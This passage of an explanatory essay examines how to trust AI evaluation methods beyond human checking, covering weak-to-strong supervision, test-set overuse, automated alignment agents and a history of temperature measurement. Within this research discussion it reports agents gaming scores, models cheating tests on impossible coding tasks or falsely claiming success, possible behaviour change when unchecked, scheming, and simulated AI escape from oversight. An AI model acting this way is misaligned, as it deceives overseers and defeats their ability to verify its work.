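V is the variance of the scores on each kind of claim, and D is the difference between the two average scores. Suppose the averages are equal and the standard deviation is 3 for the mathematics scores and 1 for the political scores. Relative confidence is then 4.5/5, or 90%, which is what we want. If both standard deviations are 3, it is 50%. Every easy-to-hard or unsupervised method had a relative confidence below 60%, though some had an AUROC above 0.8 on the mathematics.

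The methods got these low scores for different reasons. According to *3 Challenges and 2 Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2026), a shorter account of the same work, some unsupervised methods had learned to separate mathematics from politics. Bootstrapping classified all the politically liberal answers as correct.

### Failures that nobody would notice

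These experiments are a good reason to distrust scores on standard test sets, but they do not show that every easy-to-hard method is fragile. Canavan and colleagues did not test fine-tuning or any weak-to-strong method, and they left some remedies untried, such as using rough labels from a weak classifier to rebalance the training set. They also acknowledge that some of the datasets are unrealistic, especially the mixture of mathematics and politics, where the two kinds of text are easy to tell apart.

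Canavan and colleagues mainly warn that such failures may go unnoticed. Suppose a company uses one of these methods to detect AI systems that break the law in ways people would not notice. If the method instead follows some other prominent feature, the company has no answer key to reveal the mistake and may find out only after serious harm. Canavan and colleagues recommend test sets that contain the difficulties expected in real use, but they add that a method could pass their own tests and then meet a difficulty nobody had foreseen.

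### From small models to a production model

*Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (Wen et al.) studied the case in which a weaker model supplies the labels. A Qwen model with 0.5 billion parameters supervised a Qwen student with 4 billion on predicting which of two chatbot replies people prefer. Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four existing methods and reached a performance gap recovered (PGR) of 0.23, where 1 would match a fully supervised student.

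Nine AI agents running on Claude Opus 4.6 then worked on the problem for five more days. They proposed ideas, ran experiments and shared their findings, and their best idea reached a PGR of 0.97. The search took 800 agent-hours and cost about $18,000. Some agents also found ways to score without solving the task. The researchers disqualified the entries they caught, but testing on a second set of problems may not expose every shortcut. They report that on mathematics and code, ideas that relied on patterns in the dataset also did well on separate test problems that were meant to be different.

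Wen and colleagues next applied two of the ideas to mathematics and code, where the task was to judge whether solutions were correct. They allowed themselves to retune each method's settings but not to change the method. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) gives the results:

| Idea | PGR on mathematics | PGR on code |
|---|---|---|
| Best idea | 0.94 | 0.47 |
| Second idea | 0.75 | Made the student worse |

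The best idea scored 0.47 on code, which was still about double the best result from the methods that people had tuned. The second idea depended heavily on the answers the student would have given without training, and those were much less accurate on code than on mathematics. Testing on the chatbot task alone would not have revealed this dependence.

One method reached a PGR of 0.78 on the small models. It estimates how likely each weak label is to be wrong, combines that estimate with the strong model's own preference, and trains the student on the corrected labels. The researchers also tried it on Claude Sonnet 4, a much larger model, using Anthropic's production training system and a different set of chatbot preferences. The best version improved the score by 0.5 points, which was within the noise.

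(Anthropic's summary calls this the agents' "most effective method", and The Decoder's *Claude beat human researchers on an alignment task* also describes it as the best one. The technical report identifies it as the 0.78 idea, so the idea that reached 0.97 may not have had a production trial at all.)

Wen and colleagues suspect that they failed to elicit the production model's knowledge. They asked it to choose between replies A and B with a single token, and its preferences were too weak to correct many labels. They did not let it reason first, and they did not try other ways of scoring the replies. If they are right, the idea might work with better questions. But they also conclude that the agents' ideas tend to exploit features of the data and models they were developed on, and the production trial doesn't show how much each explanation contributed.

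### How repeated scoring turns a test into a selection tool

Wen and colleagues admit that unlimited scoring made their test set "essentially" a validation set, which is data that developers use to choose between methods. Limiting submissions helped only when the limit was very strict, about ten submissions in hundreds of hours of work.

Choosing the method with the highest score tends to favor one that happened to suit the test questions, as with the ten versions of the marker tested on the same 400 proofs. An automated search can try many more than ten methods.

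Suppose 100 methods all have a true accuracy of 70%, and we test each on the same 500 questions. The standard error of each score is:

√(0.7 × 0.3 / 500) ≈ 2.05 percentage points

If their luck is independent, the best of the 100 will score about 2.5 standard errors above its true accuracy on average. It will appear to be about 75% accurate and drop back to about 70% on fresh questions. The inflation grows with the number of methods, but slowly:

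| Equally good methods tried | Average inflation in standard errors | Inflation on 500 questions |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 points |
| 10 | 1.5 | 3.2 points |
| 100 | 2.5 | 5.1 points |
| 1,000 | 3.2 | 6.6 points |

Five points can make a large difference to PGR. If the weak supervisor gets 60% and the fully supervised student gets 75%, the gap is 15 points, so a lucky five-point gain would raise PGR by about 0.33.

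The inflation is smaller when the methods differ in true accuracy. If their true accuracies vary around 70% with a standard deviation of four points, the best of 100 will score about 81% and have a true accuracy of about 79%. Most of its lead is real, because a test with a standard error of two points can usually distinguish such methods. Shared luck also reduces the inflation. If three-quarters of the variance due to luck comes from questions that raise or lower every method's score equally, the inflation from choosing among equally good methods is halved.

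### How much over-use matters in practice

These two effects may explain why over-using a test often does little harm. *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set* (Fregonara, Viering and van Gemert, 2026) compares choosing a model's settings on the test set with choosing them on separate validation data, using 36,000 models trained on five image and language datasets. Choosing on the test set inflated the scores, but in 20 of 24 comparisons the average inflation was smaller than the ordinary variation between runs. The ranking of the models hardly changed. In almost half of the runs on one image dataset, both procedures led to the same settings, so the scores were not inflated.

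Each of those searches tried only 30 settings, drawn at random. An AI agent can try many more and use each score to decide what to try next. *cua-speedrun* (2026) describes a coding agent that looked for a way to predict a model's score on 107 computer tasks from its results on 32 of them. The agent could check its predictions against six models, and the researchers withheld a seventh. Over 34 versions of the method, the prediction error on the six models fell from 2.43 percentage points to 0.01. On the seventh, it rose from 3.90 to 4.00. The error on the seventh was already about 1.5 points higher at the start, but almost all of the later improvement on the six came from fitting them too closely.

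A larger test set does not always prevent a procedure from accepting updates that bring no real improvement. *Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?* (2026) describes a procedure that repeatedly chose the best of several updates using the same 2,000-item test. Of the updates it accepted, 75 (nearly 20%) brought no real improvement. With 10,000 items, it still accepted 71 such updates.

The agent's instructions matter too. *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit* (Bertran, Roth and Wu, 2026) tested Claude-based research agents on eight machine-learning problems. When the agents had neutral instructions and no direct access to the validation data, their gains mostly held up on fresh data. When they had direct access and were told to maximize the validation score at all costs, they overfitted. At 38 of 102 checkpoints, the validation score was more than 10% better than the score on withheld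 data.

Bertran and colleagues suggest a way to detect this. They summarize the winning method in at most 32 tokens and give the summary to a new agent, which has the training data but not the validation data. A summary this short can include the type of model and the main settings, but has little room for details of particular validation questions. If the new agent gets a similar result, the improvement is probably real. In their experiments, this check flagged every checkpoint that had exploited the validation data and 9% of those that had not.

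They also tried telling the agents only whether each submission beat the previous best. The agents did at least as well as when they saw full scores. Because each reply contains so little information, there is a mathematical limit on how much the scores can be inflated. With 50 submissions and 5,000 questions, the first accepted model's score is within about 2.4 percentage points of its true accuracy, and the seventh's is within about 4.7, with 95% confidence overall.

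For an expert tier of 400 proofs, the same guarantees would widen to about 8 and 17 points. The committee would do better to let its developers reuse one set of proofs to choose a marker, and to hold back a second set until the choice is final.

### A search with separate tests

The follow-up study, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026), used such a separation and got much better transfer. Agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 developed training methods to reduce ten kinds of bad behavior in small language models, including deception and sycophancy (agreeing with whatever the user believes). The agents could see their scores on three to five benchmarks for each behavior. The researchers kept another benchmark hidden and also ran Petri, an automated audit in which a language model invents a scenario, converses with the model under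 test, and judges its behavior.

Each test had a different role:

1. The agents used the visible benchmarks to improve their methods.
2. The researchers used the hidden benchmark to choose among the leading methods.
3. They used Petri to test the chosen method, and did not select anything by its results.

For all ten behaviors, the method with the highest visible score also beat the untrained model on the hidden benchmark. The methods chosen for further testing kept their advantage on models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large, and Petri detected less of the bad behavior in almost every comparison. This is good evidence that automated searches can find methods that work beyond one dataset and one small model.

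The variety of visible benchmarks probably mattered. When Chen and colleagues gave a team of agents only one benchmark for prompt injection (hidden instructions in the material a model reads), the winning method closed 70.9% of the gap between the untrained model and a perfect score. On two other benchmarks for the same behavior, it widened the gap by 11.9% and closed 2.0% of it, respectively. In a larger experiment on harmful requests, three teams each improved on their own benchmark, but their winning methods brought almost no average improvement on the others.

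Methods that ranked higher on the visible benchmarks also did not always do better in the audit. On deception, where a lower Petri score is safer, the untrained model scored 7.5, a mid-ranked method 5.4, and the top method 5.7. The last two scores are too close to tell apart. We would expect this if much of the top method's lead came from luck or from features of the visible benchmarks. However, the researchers audited only four methods for each of two behaviors and could not rule out small real gains.

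Some of the damage may also have gone undetected. The researchers rejected any method that caused a statistically significant loss of general ability, but their tests were too small to detect losses under about 11 to 13 points. Instruction-following scores fell in all ten cases, by 9.5 to 12 points in five of them. No single drop was large enough to reject a method, but a drop in every case is hard to attribute to chance.

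The study also had Claude Sonnet 5 develop training data for a large model, an early version of Claude Opus 4.8. The best solution closed 65% of the gap to a perfect Petri score, compared with 72% for the released model. The agent searched directly on the large model instead of bringing over an idea from a small one, so this apparently much larger improvement is not directly comparable with the earlier trial's +0.5 points. The agent also used Petri to choose among more than 50 solutions, so Petri was no longer a separate test.

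Chen and colleagues limit their conclusions to behaviors that benchmarks or automated audits can measure. Their agents did not have to rely on labels from a weaker supervisor, so the study does not show that the earlier weak-to-strong ideas would now succeed. Petri's judge is a language model with no answer key, and it could miss the same problems as the Claude agents that designed the methods.

### Separating the causes of a failure

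A lower score on a retest can come from over-use of the first test, a change of data, a change of model, or several of these at once. Suppose the committee chooses a marker because it scored 75% on 500 proofs. It then trains the same method on two base models and tests both on two kinds of fresh proof. These scores are invented:

| | Original base model | New base model |
|---|---|---|
| Fresh proofs of the same kind | 70% | 66% |
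| Proofs from another field | 62% | 51% |

Apart from ordinary sampling error, the fall from 75% to 70% is due to over-use, because only the questions changed. Changing only the field lowers the score by another eight points, and changing only the base model lowers it by another four. Changing both lowers it by 19 points, more than the 12 expected from adding the two separate drops, so the new model has particular trouble with the other field.

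Most of the failures in Canavan and colleagues' experiments came from changing the problems while keeping the model and method the same. The fall from 0.87 to 0.67 on the commands came from a change of model. The production trial by Wen and colleagues changed the model, the data and the training system together, and the idea it tried came from a search that had reused its own test, so the trial alone can't show which of these caused the failure. To find out what went wrong, Anthropic could try the same idea on the small models with the production data, and on Claude Sonnet 4 with the original data.

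Each cause has a different remedy. Developers can deal with over-use by keeping a test sealed and opening it only once. A change of model is harder to avoid, because developers keep replacing their models, but they can repeat the labeled tests on each new one. They can test changes of data only between kinds of problem that people can label. If the other field in the bottom row were research that nobody can check, the committee could fill in the top row but not the bottom one.

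## Assumptions that would carry a result beyond human checking

To say anything about research that nobody can check, the committee has to rely on the resemblance premise, which says that target problems resemble checkable ones in every respect that affects accuracy. That premise covers too much for anyone to test as a whole. We can divide it into narrower bridging assumptions and ask what would count against each:

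| Assumption | Evidence against it |
|---|---|
| Performance changes gradually as problems get harder | Accuracy drops sharply between two neighboring levels |
| The model uses the same mechanism on easy and hard problems | Altering one component changes easy answers but not hard ones |
| Simulated supervisors make the same kinds of mistake as real people | Equally accurate labels from people and from a small model produce students of different quality |
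| Pretraining did not supply the answers to the hard test problems | The method works on old questions but not on equally hard new ones |
| The model behaves the same way when nobody can check its answers | Its answers change when it is told that nobody will check |
| Separate pieces of evidence do not share a flaw | One mistaken premise would explain several good results |

One clear failure can refute an assumption, but successes on checkable problems cannot establish it for target problems.

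### Gradual change and an unchanged mechanism

If accuracy changes slowly with difficulty, results at the levels people can check help predict results at the level just beyond. The best evidence for this assumption comes from Hase and colleagues, who found that easy examples lost some but not all of their value as the gap in difficulty grew. They also found that high-school examples worked nearly as well as college ones for Llama-2 models with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters. Within that range, larger models were no harder to supervise with easy questions.

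A trend can still end abruptly. In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) had weaker language models oversee stronger ones in four games, such as judging a debate or finding a hidden flaw in a program. They describe skill at each game as flat until a model has the minimum general ability the game requires, then rising steadily, then flat again once more ability no longer helps. Someone with data only from the rising part would have no warning that skill was about to level off.

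A steady trend in scores can also hide a change in how the marker judges proofs. Suppose the marker is right 95% of the time when it checks every step and 55% of the time when it judges by style. At three increasing levels of difficulty, it checks every step in 90%, 80% and 70% of the proofs. Its accuracy is then 91%, 87% and 83%, and extending the straight line gives 79% at the next level. But if the next level contains only proofs too long for it to check, its accuracy will be 55%. An intervention test might detect the switch before it shows in the scores.

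### Models that are good at predicting people

Experiments on weak-to-strong supervision usually replace human supervisors with small models. Burns and colleagues name two ways in which their experiments differ from the situation they care about, both of which could make the results too optimistic.

"Weak-to-Strong Generalization" identifies imitation saliency as one difference between its experiments and humans supervising stronger models. A concept is salient to a model if a little training is enough to bring it out. Future models will probably be very good at predicting what people think and say, because they learn from so much human writing. Training them on human labels might therefore just teach them to give the answers a person would give. The student models in the experiments had no similar preparation for imitating their supervisors, because they weren't pretrained to predict what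 small models say.

The students agreed with their supervisors more often than the supervisors were right, so they did copy some mistakes. A student that was always right would agree with its supervisor only as often as the supervisor was right. Suppose a supervisor answers 60% of yes-or-no questions correctly, the student answers 80% correctly, and they agree on 76%. They must then both be wrong on 18% of the questions, so 90% of the student's mistakes are also its supervisor's. If their mistakes were independent, that share would be 40%.

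Burns and colleagues also found that larger students agreed with their supervisors less than smaller ones, although their greater capacity should have made copying easier. But this trend might reverse with human supervisors, because larger models are usually better at predicting people.

One suggested check is to have third-grade children supervise the strongest available models, and to compare the results with supervision by an equally accurate small model. Suppose the children and the small model each label 70% of the questions correctly. If a strong model reaches 85% accuracy when trained on the small model's labels but only 72% when trained on the children's, then small models are a poor substitute for people. Easy-to-hard training with correct labels avoids teaching the model any mistakes, but it doesn't rule out that the model has learned to predict what people would say.

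### Answers the model has already read

The other disanalogy is pretraining leakage. GPT-4's pretraining data very likely included simple science questions like those in the tests, for instance from online forums, so the weak labels may only have had to bring out answers people had already written down. A model that surpasses human knowledge will have some abilities that no text demonstrates, perhaps acquired through reinforcement learning. Burns and colleagues expect these abilities to be harder to bring out.

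In one experiment, AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, supplied labels for DINO, a family of newer vision models. A simple classifier trained on DINO's activations with AlexNet's labels recovered about 40% to 60% of the gap between AlexNet's accuracy and the accuracy the classifier reached when trained on correct labels. DINO's pretraining used images without labels, so weak labels can bring out an ability that was never demonstrated in pretraining. However, people had named and labeled all the categories in the test, so the experiment did not involve knowledge that people lack.

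Burns and colleagues suspect that leakage helps prompting more than fine-tuning, because prompts may work especially well on tasks that resemble the pretraining data. If so, the high recovery rates that Hase and colleagues obtained by putting examples in the prompt could be among the most inflated. But fine-tuning gave them similar recovery rates on three of their four datasets, so leakage probably didn't inflate the prompting results much more than the fine-tuning results, though it could have inflated both.

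### When nobody can check

A model may answer carefully when a good answer is within reach and bluff when it isn't. Training that rewards convincing answers can produce this behavior without any plan to deceive. Bowkis and colleagues report that it appears to get worse on harder tasks. On impossible coding tasks, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time by default, and GPT-5.5 falsely claimed success in 29% of samples. Developers have since released newer models, so these rates may be out of date.

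The design is useful because any claim to have solved an impossible task is known to be false. The committee could test the model that wrote the Yang–Mills proof in the same way, by asking it to prove statements that mathematicians know to be false but that are not obviously false, and counting how often it returns a "proof" instead of reporting failure. A high rate would be a reason to distrust its long proofs in general.

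The committee could also tell its marker that Lean will check half of its verdicts and that nobody can check the others. If the marker's verdicts on the same proofs changed, the assumption would be false. If they didn't change, that would be weaker evidence for it, because the marker might ignore the message and judge from the proof itself whether people could check it.

### Ten papers that share an assumption

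Bowkis and colleagues argue that a collection of studies can look much stronger than it is, even if no study contains a mistake. Every study leaves some uncertainty, and the uncertainties are often correlated. In their hypothetical example, an AI agent writes ten papers, each providing evidence that its successor is not scheming (pursuing a hidden goal). If all ten rely on the same theory of how models behave, and the theory is wrong, all ten may be misleading.

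Suppose the committee has ten favorable studies of its marker. Each would certainly be favorable if the marker is reliable, and has a one-third chance of being favorable if it isn't. If the studies are independent, together they favor the reliable marker by:

3^10 = 59,049 to 1

Now suppose there is a 10% chance that an assumption behind all ten is false, and that in this case even an unreliable marker would pass every study. The ratio becomes:

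1 / (0.1 + 0.9 × (1/3)^10) ≈ 10 to 1

Another thousand studies that share the same assumption could not raise the ratio above 10 to 1. One study that doesn't depend on the assumption would help the committee more.

Correlations like this can come from AI agents with the same weights and training data, from reviewers with the same biases, or from a common research method. Reviewers may also miss mistakes that no human researcher would make. Bowkis and colleagues give the example of an agent that names a test file "scheming_test.py", which reveals the purpose of the test to the model taking it.

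Comparing studies in pairs does not always expose correlated flaws. Suppose two studies each have a 50% chance of being flawed, independently, and a third is flawed whenever exactly one of the other two is. Any two of the studies are independent, but if we know whether two of them are flawed, we also know whether the third is. The correlations can also change suddenly. If a new model learned to influence its own training, every paper that assumed models couldn't do this would become unreliable at once.

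One remedy Bowkis and colleagues mention is a Bayesian belief network, a diagram that records how conclusions depend on one another and with what probabilities. It can include only dependencies someone has noticed. Another is to base the decision on a few key papers, but if an AI agent selects them, people have to trust its selection.

The committee could start by listing whose judgment each result depends on. Specialists wrote the answer key for the committee's expert tier, and if the committee trained a probe on their verdicts, the probe may share their misconceptions. The planted errors in Lean-checked proofs don't depend on specialists' opinions in the same way. A marker that does well on both the expert tier and the planted errors therefore has better support than one that does well on the expert tier and agrees with the probe.

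### Three claims about a training proxy

Bowkis and colleagues also analyze the assumptions in terms of tasks. The true task is what people want the model to do, and the training proxy is a related task that is easier to supervise. For success on the proxy to carry over, they say, three claims have to be true:

1. Performance on the proxy reliably indicates performance on the true task.
2. That link survives the move from training to deployment.
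3. Performance on the tasks also survives the move.

For the marker, the proxy is judging school proofs and the true task is judging research proofs. Suppose people wrote all the proofs used in training, but an AI system writes the ones in deployment. The first claim is that a marker that judges school proofs well also judges research proofs well. The second is that this remains true for AI-written proofs, and the third is that the marker judges AI-written proofs at least as well as human-written ones.

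Bowkis and colleagues are less worried about the second and third claims. They point to promising ways to maintain performance when conditions change, such as online learning, in which developers keep training the model on data from deployment. Online learning could help the marker keep up with AI-written school proofs, because people can label those. It is harder to see how online learning would confirm the second claim, which again needs labels for research proofs.

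### Moving the limit of supervision

Researchers can rehearse the step beyond human checking at levels where people still know the answers. The school grades and college questions used by Hase and colleagues suggest a design:

1. Choose a level, such as grade 5, as the limit of supervision. People educated to that level label questions up to it, and the researchers seal all the labels above it.
2. Train the model and make every choice without the sealed labels.
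3. Write down a prediction of its accuracy at the next level, and how large an error would count as a failure.
4. Unseal the labels for that level and score the model.
5. Raise the limit to that level and repeat.

The questions should be private and newly written to reduce pretraining leakage. Using real students as supervisors would also help address imitation saliency.

The researchers can compare two ways of predicting the results. In these invented results, one method extends the trend by subtracting the latest drop in accuracy from the latest score. The other uses the formula for three judges to make a prediction from how often several models agree.

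| Limit of supervision | Next level | Predicted from the trend | Predicted from agreement | Measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grade 5 | Grade 8 | 93% | 95% | 92% |
| Grade 8 | High school | 88% | 94% | 88% |
| High school | First year of university | 84% | 92% | 85% |
| First year of university | Final year of university | 82% | 91% | 79% |
| Final year of university | Graduate school | 73% | 90% | 76% |

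The trend is never off by more than three points, while agreement overestimates accuracy by three points at first and by 14 at the end. Researchers who saw this would stop using agreement to predict accuracy on harder problems. This comparison is probably the most useful thing the experiment could show, since people would have to rely on these tools when there are no labels.

If an error of more than five points counts as a failure, the trend has five successes and no failures. That is less impressive than it sounds. If each prediction fails with probability p, independently, the chance of five successes is (1 − p)^5. The highest failure rate that still gives at least a 5% chance of this record is:

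p = 1 − 0.05^(1/5) ≈ 0.45

After five successes in a row, the failure rate could still be as high as 45% at 95% confidence. To bring this limit below 10%, the researchers would need 29 successes in a row, but there aren't that many levels of education. Repeating the experiment in six subjects would give 30 predictions, but predictions for biology and chemistry might succeed or fail together if they use the same model and method.

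Even the 45% applies to the next step only if that step is like the earlier ones, which is the assumption in question. At every earlier step, somebody already knew the answers, and people had taught the subject and written about it. None of this is true of the step beyond what specialists can check. Someone who expects the method to break down there would also have predicted five successes. A failure would tell us more, because we would have little reason to trust a method beyond graduate school if it could not get from high school to university.

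### How scientists measured heat beyond the thermometer

Scientists once faced a similar problem with temperature. In the 18th century they relied on mercury thermometers, but mercury can freeze in a Siberian winter and boils well below the heat of a pottery kiln. *Inventing Temperature* (Chang, 2004) describes how they extended the scale in both directions, and NYU's lecture notes on the book summarize the main episodes.

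A verdict of "correct" looks the same on a 1,147-page proof as on a school exercise, so it doesn't show whether the proof was too hard for the checker to judge. Thermometer readings can have the same problem. Between 1733 and 1743, the explorer Johann Gmelin recorded −120°F in Siberia and wrote that his thermometer left no doubt about the excessive cold. The reading was false because the mercury had frozen, but nothing about the number showed that the thermometer had passed its limit.

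In 1837, Claude Pouillet measured low temperatures with several instruments. One was a thermocouple, which measures temperature by the electric current across a junction of two metals, and which he had compared with an air thermometer. It gave the freezing point of mercury as −40.5°C, and six alcohol thermometers gave readings within half a degree of that. The modern figure is about −38.8°C, so the readings were closer to one another than to the true value. Still, an error of less than two degrees was a great improvement on Gmelin's.

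The potter Josiah Wedgwood measured high temperatures with pieces of clay that shrink when heated. According to the Royal Society's *Degrees Wedgwood* (2023), an unheated piece fitted the widest part of a tapering brass gauge, and after firing it fitted further along, next to a mark that gave the temperature. To connect his scale to Fahrenheit's, Wedgwood used the expansion of silver, which he could compare with mercury at lower temperatures and with clay at higher ones. He concluded that one of his degrees equaled 130 of Fahrenheit's, which put the melting point of copper at 4,587°F, compared with the modern figure of 1,984°F.

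Chemistry World's *Taming the fiery heat of kiln and furnace* reports that the chemist Louis-Bernard Guyton de Morveau used the expansion of a platinum rod to show that Wedgwood's scale needed serious revision. Others measured how much ice a hot object melted or how long it took to cool. Each method relied on an unproven assumption, such as that platinum expands evenly or that an object cools at a predictable rate. Their results for copper ranged from 1,450°F to 2,548°F. Chang argues that these methods were each as poorly established as Wedgwood's, and that their main strength was their agreement with each other.

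When a new method extends a measurement, Chang requires it to agree with the old method where their ranges overlap and to fit whatever people already know about the new range. The committee could follow this approach by checking several of its own methods on the 400 proofs that specialists have judged, keeping those that work, and comparing their verdicts on proofs that nobody can judge. It could also reject any verdict that conflicts with a known fact, such as a verdict of "correct" on a proof whose conclusion has a counterexample.

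The comparison fails partly because markers and probes often learn from the same text and labels, so they may share errors. Platinum, ice and air were unlikely to share an error because they respond to heat through different physical processes. Temperature also varies along a single scale, but a proof can be hard because of its length, its subject or the new idea it requires.

A model may also behave differently when nobody can check its answers, whereas a furnace behaves the same whether or not its temperature is within the thermometer's range. Wedgwood's mistake could go uncorrected for years without causing a disaster. Scientists eventually had better instruments and a theory of heat that explained why the methods should agree. Developers may have to decide whether to trust a model long before they have anything similar.

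### By degrees, at a break, or only with a theory

Some researchers expect oversight to get worse gradually. Buck Shlegeris, who studies ways of controlling untrusted AI systems, argues in *Scalable oversight as a quantitative rather than qualitative problem* (2024) that the main limit is usually cost. People could eventually judge most of a model's actions given enough time, but checking every action this way would be too expensive. If a company spent its whole project budget checking one dangerous action by a model not much smarter than humans, he finds it implausible that the company would miss the danger. He accepts that some actions could be too subtle to catch even with that much checking.

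Engels and colleagues also treat oversight as a matter of degree, and estimate its chance of success from the difference in ability between the overseer and the system being overseen. At a gap of 400 Elo points, the stronger of two chess players would be expected to score about 10 points in 11 games. Even with a chain of intermediate models to help bridge a gap of that size, the estimated chance of successful oversight ranged from 9.4% in a simulated AI escape to 51.7% in debate, and it was lower still for stronger systems. Trends like these are informative about resources and ability gaps that researchers can measure, but they come from games with known outcomes.

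Others think oversight may change fundamentally at the limit of human ability. Evan Hubinger, a researcher at Anthropic, argues in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* that overseeing systems less capable than people should not be very hard, because people can find out what went wrong and fix it. With a smarter system, they can no longer reliably obtain the ground truth, so they lose the means to correct their methods. Carlsmith, in *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, considers it an open question how far AI assistance can extend human judgment. He doubts it could help average online gig workers evaluate new research in string theory.

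A researcher can expect a break without expecting failure. Jan Leike, who has led alignment teams at OpenAI and Anthropic, wrote in his January 2026 post *Alignment is not solved* that the problem increasingly looks solvable. But Transformer's *No, alignment isn’t solved* quotes him as saying that researchers are still working "on easy mode", because today's models "aren't really superhuman yet".

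Bowkis and colleagues want either a theory of generalization or better evaluation of the true task before anyone relies on a training proxy. Burns and colleagues similarly write that strong benchmark results alone will not provide enough trust for high-stakes uses, and that researchers must understand when and why their methods work. One open question they list is whether scaling laws can reliably predict errors across many orders of magnitude.

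These positions conflict less than they seem to, because they partly concern different problems. Shlegeris mainly describes labels that cost too much, and researchers can test a trend there by paying for a few of them. Hubinger describes labels that nobody can reliably produce at any price, so researchers can't test a trend this way.

A theory of generalization would also need testing, and the moving limit provides a way to test it. Suppose the trend predicts that a method will succeed at the next level, the theory predicts that it will fail, and the unsealed labels show that it failed. A few such results would be better support for applying the theory to problems that nobody can check than many successes that the trend had also predicted.
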